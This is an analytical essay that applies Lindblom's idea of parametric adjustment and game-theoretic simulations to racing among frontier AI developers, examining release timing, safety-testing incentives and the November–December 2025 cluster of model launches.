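# Parametric adjustment and competitive racing among frontier AI developers

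## What is parametric adjustment, and does it describe AI developers?

Parametric adjustment is a way of making decisions in which one actor takes others' moves as given and fits its own choice to them, without negotiating or trying to change what they do. The economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom named it in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), a book about how agencies, parties and interest groups arrive at workable policies when nobody is in charge of the whole. His examples came from government, but businesses also adjust this way, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems are obvious candidates. When one of them launches a model, the others have to decide whether to launch sooner, whether to aim for a stronger model than they had planned, and whether they still have time for all their scheduled safety tests. These separate reactions might lead to a tolerable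 outcome, or they might gradually weaken safety.

### Lindblom's definition

Lindblom describes two decision makers, X and Y. X adjusts to the decisions Y has already made and to those X expects Y to make. X does not try to induce a response from Y "as a recognized condition of making his own decision effective". X also leaves out "any consideration of the consequences of his decision for Y". Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, quote the whole passage and restate it in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

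Because the definition covers expected decisions, X need not wait for Y to move. A company that moves its launch to February after hearing that a rival plans to launch in March is still adjusting parametrically, as long as it does not consider how the rival would respond. On Scharpf and Mohr's reading, X needs to know only the current situation and what each of its own possible moves would bring if nothing else changed. It does not need to know Y's aims or options. Standard game theory requires far more of its players, who have to reason about each other's reasoning without end.

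The clause about inducing a response excludes only cases in which X's decision needs Y's response to work. Y may still respond, and X may know it. X is indifferent to Y rather than hostile, since the move may hurt or help Y and neither effect plays a part in the choice.

### The other eleven methods

Parametric adjustment is one of twelve methods of what Lindblom called partisan mutual adjustment. "Partisan" means only that each actor pursues some interest of its own. A partisan in this sense need not be aggressive or narrow-minded (Petković 2007, *Kako shvatiti inkrementalizam?*, "How should we understand incrementalism?"). Lindblom divided the twelve methods into adaptive adjustment, in which an actor changes only its own conduct, and manipulated adjustment, in which it tries to change another's.

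Adaptive adjustment takes three forms: parametric, deferential and calculated. In deferential adjustment, as in parametric adjustment, X leaves Y's conduct alone, but X also takes care not to harm Y's interests. For example, an AI company that finds a serious flaw in a rival's model might say nothing in public until the rival has fixed it. Scharpf and Mohr set aside calculated adjustment as a mixed form of little theoretical interest.

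Manipulated adjustment has nine forms. Negotiation, bargaining, partisan discussion, compensation and reciprocity all work through some kind of voluntary agreement. Scharpf and Mohr describe authoritarian prescription and unconditional manipulation as direct and indirect forms of hierarchical control. Prior decision means moving first, so that others have to adapt. In indirect manipulation, one party persuades a third to use its influence on another, as a company would if it lobbied a government to impose a rule on its competitors. Scharpf and Mohr call the list "extremely heterogeneous", with some reason. For AI developers, the important distinction is between adapting to a rival and trying to change what the rival does. Prior decision is a borderline case, because from the outside it can look like any other launch.

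### Coordination without a coordinator

Lindblom's larger claim was that "people can coordinate with each other without anyone's coordinating them". He considered a set of decisions coordinated when adjustments among them have to some degree avoided, reduced, counterbalanced or outweighed the harm that any one of them does to the others.

Lindblom's everyday examples are persuasive. In a 1983 talk in Minnesota, which Kolderie (1983) wrote up in *Two Different Ways of Doing Something*, he pointed to people who walk fast towards each other on a crowded sidewalk without colliding, and to the string quartet that plays without a conductor. If a fire alarm rang, he said, the audience would not stop to elect a chairman; people would each head for the nearest door, in fairly good order. His biggest example was the market, which supplies food and energy worldwide without a centre. Petković reports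 that Lindblom described his 1965 book similarly, as the work of an economist who had applied the market's method of mutual adjustment to politics.

Parametric adjustment works through hindsight. Nobody has to foresee the whole pattern, because each decision quickly becomes part of the past to which the next decision adapts. An actor that misjudged the situation sees what followed and adjusts again. Lindblom thought that "chaos is not the only possible consequence" of this, and that successive approximation might follow instead. Simulations of parametric adjustment have since tested that idea more rigorously.

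Some of the evidence for coordination without a centre has little bearing on the parametric kind. Chisholm (1992), in *Coordination Without Hierarchy*, studied public transport around San Francisco, where about thirty-five organisations ran services under no common authority. Politicians and engineers called the system fragmented, but Chisholm found a good deal of coordination in it, and he objects to equating coordination with centralisation. However, the agencies' staff coordinated through informal contacts, bargains and norms of reciprocity, which puts most of what he found in Lindblom's manipulated class.

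The sidewalk example also assumes that both pedestrians want to avoid a collision. According to Kolderie's notes, Lindblom counted it as an advantage of mutual adjustment that "the overall task of coordination is also in the interest of each actor". Two companies that each want to launch first do not share such an interest over the launch, though they may share one in avoiding a disaster. Lindblom's definition of coordination also covers only harm to other decisions in the set. A member of the public injured by an unsafe model has made no decision in the set, so developers could adjust to each other smoothly by this standard and still leave that person exposed. Lindblom later narrowed his claim, suggesting in 1979 that mutual adjustment might suit "secondary issues" best and that grand issues called for broader and more speculative thinking.

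### What an AI developer can change

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each can respond to a rival's move in several ways, and three matter most for safety. It can change its release date, its capability target (how strong a model it sets out to build), or how much safety work it does, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or building safeguards against misuse.

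Rivals can observe a developer's releases more easily than its capability targets or safety work. A release is public on the day it happens. A capability target becomes visible only in the finished model, so a rival that wants to match it in time has to act on a forecast, adjusting to what Lindblom called "expected decisions". Safety work is even harder to observe, since a company can cut two weeks of testing without telling anyone. Lindblom told his Minnesota audience that good information is essential to people who coordinate by mutual adjustment. Without it, a developer may cut its own testing because it wrongly believes a competitor has done so.

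Developers also react on price. Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war as rivalry with Anthropic, China heats up* that in July 2026 OpenAI was considering a 75 per cent price cut on its flagship software to counter market gains by Claude and cheap Chinese alternatives. Some changes of plan have causes other than rivals. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that a month earlier the Trump administration, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer. A launch staggered for that reason would be neither restraint towards competitors nor a response to them.

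### The terms of the game

A reaction rule describes how one developer's choice depends on what its rivals do. One example is "launch within a month of any rival's launch." Such a rule may be just a habit and doesn't have to be clever.

A best response is the choice that serves an actor best, given what the others are doing. Suppose developers A and B can each test a new model fully or briefly before release, and the one that tests less gets to market sooner and takes customers from the other. The invented numbers below represent how well each company does by its own standards, with A's result first.

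| | B tests fully | B tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A tests briefly** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best response is to test briefly whatever B does. If B tests fully, A gets 4 by testing briefly and 3 by testing fully. If B tests briefly, A gets 2 by testing briefly and 1 by testing fully. B's results are symmetric, so B's best response is also to test briefly. Formally, a* is A's best response to B's choice b if u(a*, b) ≥ u(a, b) for every other choice a available to A, where u is A's result.

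A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can do better by changing only its own. The only one here is for both developers to test briefly. Each then gets a payoff of 2, though each would get 3 if both tested fully. This kind of game is called a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the companies move in turn, starting from full testing, A cuts its tests to gain a lead. That leaves B with a payoff of 1, so B cuts too, and then neither has any reason to change. This is a small race to the bottom, meaning a sequence of competitive responses that leaves safety lower than the competitors would have jointly chosen. The comparison with their joint choice matters because if both companies had preferred brief testing all along, the result might be terrible for the public, but competition would not have caused it.

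A race to the bottom can happen without anyone lowering a standard. Scharpf (2000), in *Notes Toward a Theory of Multilevel Governing in Europe*, recalls that American states in the early twentieth century could not limit child labour, even under progressive governments, for fear of losing market share to other states. He does not call this a race to the bottom, but the case fits. The harm was that states did not pass laws they wanted, and uniform federal rules became possible only after constitutional law changed in 1937.

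In a race to the top, rivals copy or exceed one another's safety practices. The same two developers would be in such a race if large customers avoided whichever model had less testing. Suppose a company that tests more than its rival now gets 4 and one that tests less gets 1, while the payoffs when both test the same amount stay as they were. If both start with brief testing, A gains by testing fully (4 instead of 2), and B then follows, because 3 beats 1. Only the payoffs have changed. A and B reason as before, and neither considers the other's welfare or the public's. Knowing that developers adjust parametrically is therefore not enough to predict whether safety will rise or fall.

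### Telling parametric adjustment from the rest

We can test actual cases against Lindblom's clause about inducing a response by asking whether the developer acted only to fit the rival's move or also to change what the rival does next. One way to apply this test is to ask whether the decision would still have been worth making if nothing the developer did could have changed the rival's plans.

A company might bring a launch forward by three weeks because a competitor has just released a strong model and customers are comparing products now. This is parametric adjustment, because the earlier date benefits the company even if the competitor does nothing further. It is still parametric adjustment if the competitor responds, as long as the company was not counting on that response.

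Suppose instead that a company launches first because it wants others to build around what it has done, say by adopting its format for connecting models to outside software. If rivals ignored the format, the launch would lose much of its purpose. This is prior decision, which Scharpf and Mohr describe as a less short-sighted relative of parametric adjustment. They add that moving first helps in games with several equilibria, as when any of several formats would work if everyone used it, but gains nothing in games with only one, like the game in the table above. There, if A commits early to full testing, B tests briefly and A gets 1. A company that later adopts the leader's format is adjusting parametrically, so the same episode can belong to different classes depending on whose decision is being classified.

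A company may also publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards, in the hope that competitors will copy it. This is manipulated adjustment because the company hopes to influence what others do. Arguing for the framework directly to rivals resembles partisan discussion, while expecting customers or regulators to press them is closer to indirect manipulation. But a company might publish the same framework to reassure its own staff and customers, and follow it whether or not competitors did. In that case, the hope of being copied explains little of the company's behavior.

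The test depends on a developer's motive, which is hard to observe. Companies have reasons to present a hurried launch as planned and a commercial decision as principled. Better evidence comes from what a developer said before the event and whether it kept up a practice after rivals declined to adopt it.

Real conduct mixes types of adjustment. OpenAI's price cut, as Chang reported it, responded to gains that competitors had already made, which looks parametric. But a chief executive who publicly signals a price war may also hope that competitors will hold back. This mixture is to be expected because there are only a few frontier developers and they follow each other's launches closely, so an executive would be naive never to consider how the others would respond. A wheat farmer among thousands, by contrast, can take the others' conduct as fixed because nothing he does will change it. Parametric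 adjustment probably describes AI developers best when time is short and the choice is narrow, such as whether to ship this week or next after a rival has released a model that morning.

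## When does move-by-move reaction settle, and is the result good?

Lindblom hoped that actors who keep responding to each other's latest moves would gradually reach a workable outcome. This could fail if the responses never settle, or if they settle on a bad outcome. Scharpf and Mohr tested both possibilities in a computer simulation, and mathematicians have since worked out much of the theory of when such responses settle.

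### The process as a game

Scharpf and Mohr treat parametric adjustment as a game in which players move one at a time from a given starting point. Each player chooses among a few options, such as cutting a budget, raising taxes or borrowing more. For every combination of options, their program draws each player a random payoff between 0 and 100.

At each step, the player that would gain most from changing its own option while the others keep theirs makes that change. Play ends if it reaches a Nash equilibrium. It also ends if the players return to an earlier combination of options with the same player due to move, since they would then repeat the same loop forever.

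One of these random games has four players, A to D, with two options each, which makes sixteen combinations, or cells. The table gives the payoffs in three of them. The figures in brackets are what each player would gain or lose by switching to its other option.

| Cell | Options of A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 (+77) | 69 (−44) | 46 (+33) | 18 (+19) | 153 |
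| 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 97 (−77) | 29 (+47) | 52 (+8) | 0 (+34) | 178 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 73 (0) | 76 (−47) | 99 (−49) | 38 (−18) | 286 |

Play starts in cell 1. A has the most to gain and switches, moving the game to cell 2. This costs B 40 points and D all 18 of its points, but A ignores both losses. B now has the most to gain and switches, moving the game to cell 4. Nobody can gain by switching from there (A's score would stay the same), so play stops. The total of 286 is the highest in the game. Even A, which lost 24 points when B moved, ends far above where it began.

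Scharpf and Mohr warn that this good result is not typical. Play can also pass through much worse outcomes on the way. If the same game starts in cell 13 instead, the players need twelve moves to reach cell 4. On the seventh, D moves them to cell 8, which has the lowest total payoff of all sixteen cells, because doing so raises D's own payoff from 4 to 37. A's payoff falls from 96 to 22 and B's from 80 to 10. Scharpf and Mohr judge a run only by where it ends, so their results don't count these losses.

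### How often the moves stop

Scharpf and Mohr ran 100 random games for each number of players from two to twelve, with two options per player. Play reached an equilibrium in 90 games with two players, 55 with four, 30 with six and only 6 with twelve. Extra options also made equilibrium rarer, and with six players and five options each, play reached an equilibrium in 4 of 100 games. A separate batch with six players and two options gave 24 rather than 30, so chance can shift these counts by several games.

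In a game with two players and two options, each player has a best response to each of the other's options. That makes four best responses, and since each can be either option, there are sixteen equally likely patterns. In two of these, play never settles. Suppose two AI developers must each choose one of the same two weeks for a launch. The smaller one wants to launch in the same week as its larger rival, so that reviewers compare their models, while the larger one wants a week to itself. One of them will always want to change its date. The other fourteen patterns lead to an equilibrium, so play should settle 87.5 per cent of the time.

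In *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) derive a formula that gives the same figure and extends to larger games. When two players each have a large number of options m, the chance of settling is about √(π/m), or about 18 per cent with 100 options each. A developer choosing a release date, a capability target and an amount of testing could easily have that many.

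The steep fall with the number of players depends partly on the order in which they move. About 63 per cent of random games with many players have at least one equilibrium, so the twelve-player runs probably missed most of the equilibria that existed. Heinrich and colleagues found that when players take turns in a fixed order, their chance of reaching an equilibrium shrinks towards zero as the game grows. In simulations with more than two players, picking the next player at random almost always led to an equilibrium if there was one. Players moving in a fixed order tend to get stuck in loops, which a random order eventually breaks. Scharpf and Mohr's rule, under which the player with the most to gain always moves, is also not random, which probably explains the low counts.

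Moving in a random order works because a path to an equilibrium nearly always exists. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) proves that in almost all games with an equilibrium and enough players, some chain of best responses leads from any combination of choices that is not an equilibrium to every equilibrium. This means that players who start from a good combination outside equilibrium can still end in a bad equilibrium. The theorem also requires many more players than options, whereas the AI industry has few developers with many options each. It gives no estimate of how long the process takes.

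With only two players, the order of moves doesn't affect whether play settles, but how closely their interests align matters a great deal. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, compared several kinds of two-player game. If both players always receive the same payoff, play always settles, because each response raises the shared payoff and so play can never return to an earlier position. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the chance that an equilibrium even exists is (n!)²/(2n−1)!, where n is the number of options each player has. This chance is two thirds with two options, about 4 per cent with five, and roughly 1 in 9,000 with ten. Games in which the two players' payoffs are unrelated fall in between, with one equilibrium on average.

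Most competitors have partly opposed interests. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) varied how strongly two players' payoffs were opposed. When each player had ten options and the payoffs had a correlation of −0.7, 97.3 per cent of games had at least one loop of best responses. The paper also simulated six more realistic ways of learning, including one in which each player tries to anticipate the other's next move. Loops of best responses predicted fairly well where these players also failed to settle. A little foresight therefore does not seem to be enough to make play settle.

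A loop is not necessarily bad. Two companies that keep undercutting each other's prices never reach an equilibrium, but their customers may be happy with the lower prices. When a game ended in a loop, Scharpf and Mohr gave the players their starting payoffs, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

An equilibrium can leave the players worse off as a group than when they started. Scharpf and Mohr's players moved only when they individually stood to gain, and they reached an equilibrium in 28 of 60 games with three players and three options each. Their total payoff rose in 23 of those games and fell in the other 5.

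### Care, compensation and coalitions

Scharpf and Mohr compared parametric adjustment with methods that take more account of other players. In their version of deferential adjustment, a player may move only if nobody ends up below their starting payoff. This rules out equilibria that are worse than the start, but it can also block every move. In the four-player game, A cannot leave cell 1 because B and D would lose, C and D cannot move because B would lose in either case, and B does not want to move. The players stay in cell 1 even though all four would be better off in cell 4, because getting there takes two moves and whichever comes first would hurt someone.

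To measure this more generally, they scaled the players' total payoff from 0, the lowest possible in a game, to 1, the highest. Over thirty random games with random starting points, deferential adjustment raised the total by an average of 0.13 with four players, 0.02 with eight and nothing with twelve. The gains were much larger from the worst possible starting point, reaching 0.51 with four players, because few players have anything to lose there.

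Bargaining lets the mover compensate those it harms. In cell 1, A can gain 77 points by switching, give B 40 and D 18, and keep 19. With random starting points, bargaining raised the average gain to 0.28 with four players and 0.07 with eight. These figures overstate the benefit of bargaining, because the simulated players report their losses honestly and ask for no more than they lost.

The best results came when a coalition of two or three of the eight players planned its moves together and bargained with the rest. These games reached two thirds to three quarters of the highest possible total. Much of this advantage disappeared when the coalition acted without bargaining and the outsiders responded parametrically, and most of those games never settled unless the coalition was large. Scharpf and Mohr conclude that efficient coordination without a central authority needs a rule that nobody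 may worsen another's position without their consent. AI developers are under no such rule, since competition normally involves taking a rival's customers.

### Three situations for two developers

In the last section's table, two developers who could test a model fully or briefly were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Small changes to the payoffs put them in quite different situations. The next table shows three cases. Where only one developer tests briefly, its payoff comes first.

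| Game | Both test fully | One tests briefly | Both test briefly | Starting from full testing, play ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | both testing briefly |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | both still testing fully |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | one testing briefly |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both developers again end up testing briefly, and their total payoff falls from 6 to 5 and then to 4. Scharpf and Mohr see this pattern in the inflationary spirals that competing labour unions set off. Foresight would not prevent this outcome, since even fully rational players reach it.

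In the stag hunt, a developer that cuts its tests while its rival keeps testing gets 3 instead of 4, perhaps because customers notice. Full testing therefore lasts without any agreement. Brief testing would also last if both developers had started there, because one that switched to full testing alone would get 1 instead of 2. Where the industry ends up depends on where it began.

Suppose one developer in the stag hunt cuts its tests by mistake. It can gain a point by restoring them, and its rival can gain a point by cutting its own, so the outcome depends on which reacts first. If the rival does, both are stuck with brief testing, even though the first developer was about to correct its mistake. Waiting a few weeks before responding to a competitor's lapse could therefore leave both better off, though a purely parametric player would have no reason to wait.

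In a game of Chicken, the first developer to cut its tests gets a payoff of 4. The other's payoff drops to 2, but it keeps its own tests because two poorly tested models would ruin both companies, perhaps by causing a scandal that drives customers away from AI products altogether.

This outcome depends on the developers taking turns. If both cut their tests in the same month, each unaware of the other's decision, both get 0. If both then restore full testing together, they return to where they started and may repeat the cycle. Since developers can hide how much they test, they are quite likely to decide without knowing each other's choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome is the same whether the developers move together or in turn.

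We can tell these cases apart by asking whether a developer does better with brief testing than with full testing, first when its rival tests fully and then when its rival tests briefly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, brief testing is better in both situations. In the stag hunt, it is better only if the rival also tests briefly, and in chicken only if the rival tests fully. If it is better in neither situation, the developers move to full testing from any starting point, as they did in the last section when customers avoided the less tested model.

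Move-by-move reaction works very well for choices such as a common format, where everyone would rather agree than not, even if each prefers a different solution. Simultaneous moves may not match and negotiations may drag on, but once someone goes first, the others have good reason to follow. Scharpf and Mohr cite the committees that set technical standards in international telecommunications. The committees' work overlapped a great deal, but nobody coordinated it as a whole. Whichever committee was further along set its standard, and the others took it into account. AI developers might similarly arrive at a common way of reporting test results. But the standard that wins need not be the best one. Scharpf and Mohr cite the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior solution that later choices could not dislodge.

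### Correcting mistakes as they appear

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, defended this kind of process on the grounds that people can correct their errors as they go. His example was an administrator making policy on inflation, who might try to rank every relevant value and then rate every possible outcome against them. Lindblom thought no one could do this for a complicated problem. He preferred a series of small steps, which limit the damage from any one miscalculation and let people learn quickly from what happens.

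For AI, the argument is that nobody needs to know in advance how much testing is enough. A company that tests too little will face complaints, embarrassing failures and lost customers, and test its next model for longer. Its rivals will notice and do the same. A lot of product development does work this way. If a chatbot is rude or refuses harmless requests, users complain and the developer can usually fix it within weeks.

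The argument fails when a mistake cannot be undone. Scharpf and Mohr let their players switch back to an earlier option at any time, so the route from cell 13 could pass harmlessly through the worst cell in the game. If landing in cell 8 had caused a permanent disaster, play would have ended there, five moves short of the best outcome. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published for anyone to download. It also cannot undo any deaths that a model helped cause.

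Rare disasters are especially hard to learn from. Suppose each release after brief testing has a 2 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm. Over ten releases, there is an 82 per cent chance that no such harm occurs, and the developers would then reasonably conclude that brief testing was enough. In the other 18 per cent of cases, they would learn that it was not enough only after the harm had happened.

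Correction also fails when the people harmed have no move to make. If brief testing saves both developers money, customers cannot tell the difference, and the risk falls entirely on other people, both developers will test briefly and neither will see a reason to change. Scharpf and Mohr's totals would not reveal the harm, because they add up only the players' payoffs.

Elsewhere in the paper, they call the gap between those who take part in a decision and those it affects "the core problem of normative political theory". Letting the players negotiate does not close this gap. In their view, a group is even more likely than a single actor to ignore outsiders, because its members find it hard enough to agree among themselves. Two developers agreeing on how much to test might therefore choose whatever amount suited them both, and leave the public no safer.

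Outsiders can respond to the companies' moves through courts, elections or regulators, which create consequences for a company that harms the public. This takes time, and Lindblom came to doubt that it works evenly. Scharpf and Mohr recount that by 1982 he was describing the market as a "prison". Governments depend on private investment for growth and jobs, so they avoid harming business interests even when no business is lobbying them. If he was right, the biggest AI companies will often get the benefit of the doubt from the institutions that are supposed to correct them.

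Scharpf and Mohr thought Lindblom may have gone too far in 1979, when he suggested that mutual adjustment suited secondary issues better than grand ones. They thought small steps could achieve more reform than Lindblom's critics allowed.

For AI developers, secondary and grand issues are hard to separate. The date of a launch is clearly secondary. How capable AI systems should become, and how soon, is a grand issue, but nobody decides it directly. The answer emerges from dozens of launch dates and capability targets, each of which looked reasonable at the time. The economist Alfred Kahn called this sort of result "the tyranny of small decisions", a phrase that critics soon used against Lindblom's approach. So a developer could accept Lindblom's later view in full, treat each of its own decisions as secondary, and still help to settle a grand issue by the method he had come to think unsuitable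 for it.

### What random payoffs can and cannot show

Scharpf and Mohr assigned random payoffs in what they call a "horror world," where every choice affects everyone, to find out what each method of coordination does when nothing in the situation helps it. They were not modeling a real industry. Their results show that reacting to others does not by itself lead to stability or improvement. If an industry does settle on a good outcome, the cause must be its particular payoffs or something its members do besides reacting.

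But the figure of 90 in 100 for two players is not the chance that two AI companies would settle into a stable pattern, and the finding that 23 of 28 equilibria were improvements applies even less to them. When payoffs are random, a move helps other players about as often as it hurts them, so the mover's own gain usually raises the total. Among companies competing for the same customers, however, most moves that help one will hurt another.

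Random games also contain very few of the situations people worry about most. With two players and two options, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings. Only four of those pairs, or 1 in 144, are Prisoner's Dilemmas, so a batch of 100 random games might well not include any. Scharpf and Mohr experimented with payoffs built to match well-known games but published only the random case.

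Pangallo and colleagues compare random games with the random ecosystems that the ecologist Robert May used as a baseline. May showed that large ecosystems with random links between species tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they must differ from random ones, and ecologists have spent decades trying to find out how. Pangallo and colleagues give innovation by competing firms as an example of a complicated and competitive game, which rarely settles if its payoffs are typical. They leave open whether real industries have typical payoffs. Companies, laws and customers shape an industry's payoffs, perhaps in ways that make loops rare.

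Finally, the payoffs in all these simulations stay fixed, whereas in AI they change with every major release. A new model can make last month's best response pointless, and a new competitor can enter partway through. Two developers might be moving towards an equilibrium that disappears before they reach it. The type of game can also change. A serious accident that made customers wary of poorly tested models could turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, but if both companies were already testing only briefly, each would still be waiting for the other to increase its testing first.

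## Do developers time releases and match capabilities in response to rivals?

On 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff to put other work aside and improve ChatGPT because Google was catching up. OpenAI clearly changed its plans because of a rival, but it is much harder to show that developers time their releases in response to rivals. Launches often fall close together, but they are so frequent that some would coincide even if the companies ignored each other. Research progress, money and governments also affect release dates.

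### Four launches in twenty-five days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went first. On 17 November 2025 it released Grok 4.1, which it had been trying out on a growing share of its users since the start of the month. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the model ranked first on LMArena, a site where people vote between two unlabelled answers, 31 points ahead of the best model from any other company.

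Google released Gemini 3 the day after xAI's launch. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) presented it as the company's most intelligent model in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Cai, covering the launch for Reuters, noted that it came 11 months after the previous generation and that executives stressed its lead on several leaderboards. Given the timing, xAI may have hurried to launch before Google, but it had begun its rollout more than two weeks earlier and did not give this reason in its announcement.

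Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, six days after Gemini 3. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) reported that Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of releases and that Opus 4.5 put Anthropic back in front on some coding benchmarks. Anthropic could not have built a model in six days. It could have moved the release date of one that was nearly ready, but the digest offers no evidence that it did.

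OpenAI's part is better documented because people inside the company talked to reporters. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman warned employees in late November to expect "rough vibes" as Google recovered. In a memo on 1 December, he declared a "code red". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and AI agents. He also promised a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released that model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

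### What insiders said about the motive

On launch day Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason" the model was coming out that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months.

Outside testers had used GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before Altman's memo. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* reports that the model's training data stopped at 31 August, eleven weeks before Google launched Gemini 3. OpenAI therefore cannot have built GPT-5.2 as an answer to Gemini 3.

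OpenAI may still have released GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3. The Verge's sources, as relayed by 9to5Mac, called it OpenAI's first response and expected it on 9 December. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* gives a similar account from the Wall Street Journal. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. These sources were anonymous, but Simo had a reason to play down any hurry, because OpenAI was facing lawsuits and heavy criticism for rushing models to market (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

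The two accounts conflict on whether OpenAI was reacting to Google. Simo told reporters not to see the model as a direct response to Gemini 3 and, according to Axios, denied that the release was rushed. The accounts do not conflict on how long the model took, since the anonymous sources did not claim that OpenAI built it in a fortnight. OpenAI probably had a nearly finished model and released it somewhat sooner than it otherwise would have. Nobody has published the release date OpenAI was aiming for before Gemini 3 appeared, so it is unknown how much sooner the model came out, though the difference is unlikely to have been months.

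OpenAI reacted most clearly in how it used its staff. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that the code red was to last eight weeks and that Altman postponed projects, including major sources of revenue the company was counting on to break even by 2030. Postponing that much income suggests the code red was not just for show. On 16 December OpenAI also launched an image generator meant to match the excitement around Google's Nano Banana.

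OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and over Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI seems to follow a reaction rule of moving staff to ChatGPT when a rival's product threatens it. Google had followed a similar rule three years before, when it declared a code red over ChatGPT.

Improving ChatGPT would have been worthwhile even if OpenAI could not have changed Google's plans, so the code red was parametric by the test in the first section. Altman's general attitude is harder to classify. Kahn and colleagues quote him as saying, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." A company acting on that principle cares about the consequences for its rival, which Lindblom's definition of parametric adjustment rules out. The same decision can both improve a company's product and hold back its rival, and Altman may not have separated these purposes.

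Altman may also have overreacted to Gemini 3. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, he told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared, as Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports. Visits to ChatGPT's website did fall, from over 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, but Altman had acted on a forecast of a worse outcome.

### How often developers release

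Whether four launches in 25 days is surprising depends on how often each developer usually launches models. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven developers released between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. He excluded image, video and embedding models and counted models that one company launched on the same day as one release. The average gap between releases across all seven developers fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026, though Segreto notes that much of the fall came from more companies starting to release models.

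The figures for single companies are more useful. Anyone can reproduce Segreto's averages for 2024 and 2025 from the companies' announcement dates by dividing the days between the first and last release of the year by the number of gaps between releases.

| Developer and year | Releases | First to last | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 | 13 May to 5 December, 206 days | 103 days |
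| OpenAI, 2025 | o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 31 January to 11 December, 314 days | 52 days |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 March to 22 October, 232 days | 116 days |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 24 February to 24 November, 273 days | 55 days |

For 2026 up to mid-July, Segreto gives 35 days for OpenAI and 29 for Anthropic.

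The direction is clear, but the exact numbers depend on the counting rule. Each 2024 average is based on only two gaps. The rule also leaves out the gap between the last release of one year and the first of the next. Counting from the last release of 2024 raises Anthropic's 2025 average from 55 days to 66, while OpenAI's barely changes, at 53. Anthropic's list also includes Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that some people would not call a flagship.

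OpenAI's figure for 2026 is the least reliable. After GPT-5.2, it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and GPT-5.4 on 5 March, according to Wikipedia's article *GPT 5.2*. GPT-5.5 followed in the spring and GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The four gaps between these releases span 210 days and average about 52 days, the same as in 2025. Segreto's figure of 35 days must therefore include at least one release that this list leaves out. Whether OpenAI sped up in 2026 depends on which releases count as major.

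Shorter gaps between releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress. Segreto thinks the gaps shrank partly because developers stopped saving their improvements for one big annual model, and he notes that they can make that switch only once.

### How often launches would coincide by chance

If four developers each released a model about every 50 days, without regard to one another, an average 25-day window would contain two releases. If the dates were random, the number of releases in a window would follow a Poisson distribution, and roughly one window in seven would contain four or more, as the one that began on 17 November did.

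That window was slightly more unusual because all four companies released a model in it. Each has a 39 per cent chance of releasing at least one model in a given 25 days, and the chance that all four do is only 2.4 per cent. But people picked out this window after the fact, because it was crowded. A year contains fourteen separate windows of this length, and the chance that all four companies release a model in at least one of them is 29 per cent, or higher if the window can start on any day.

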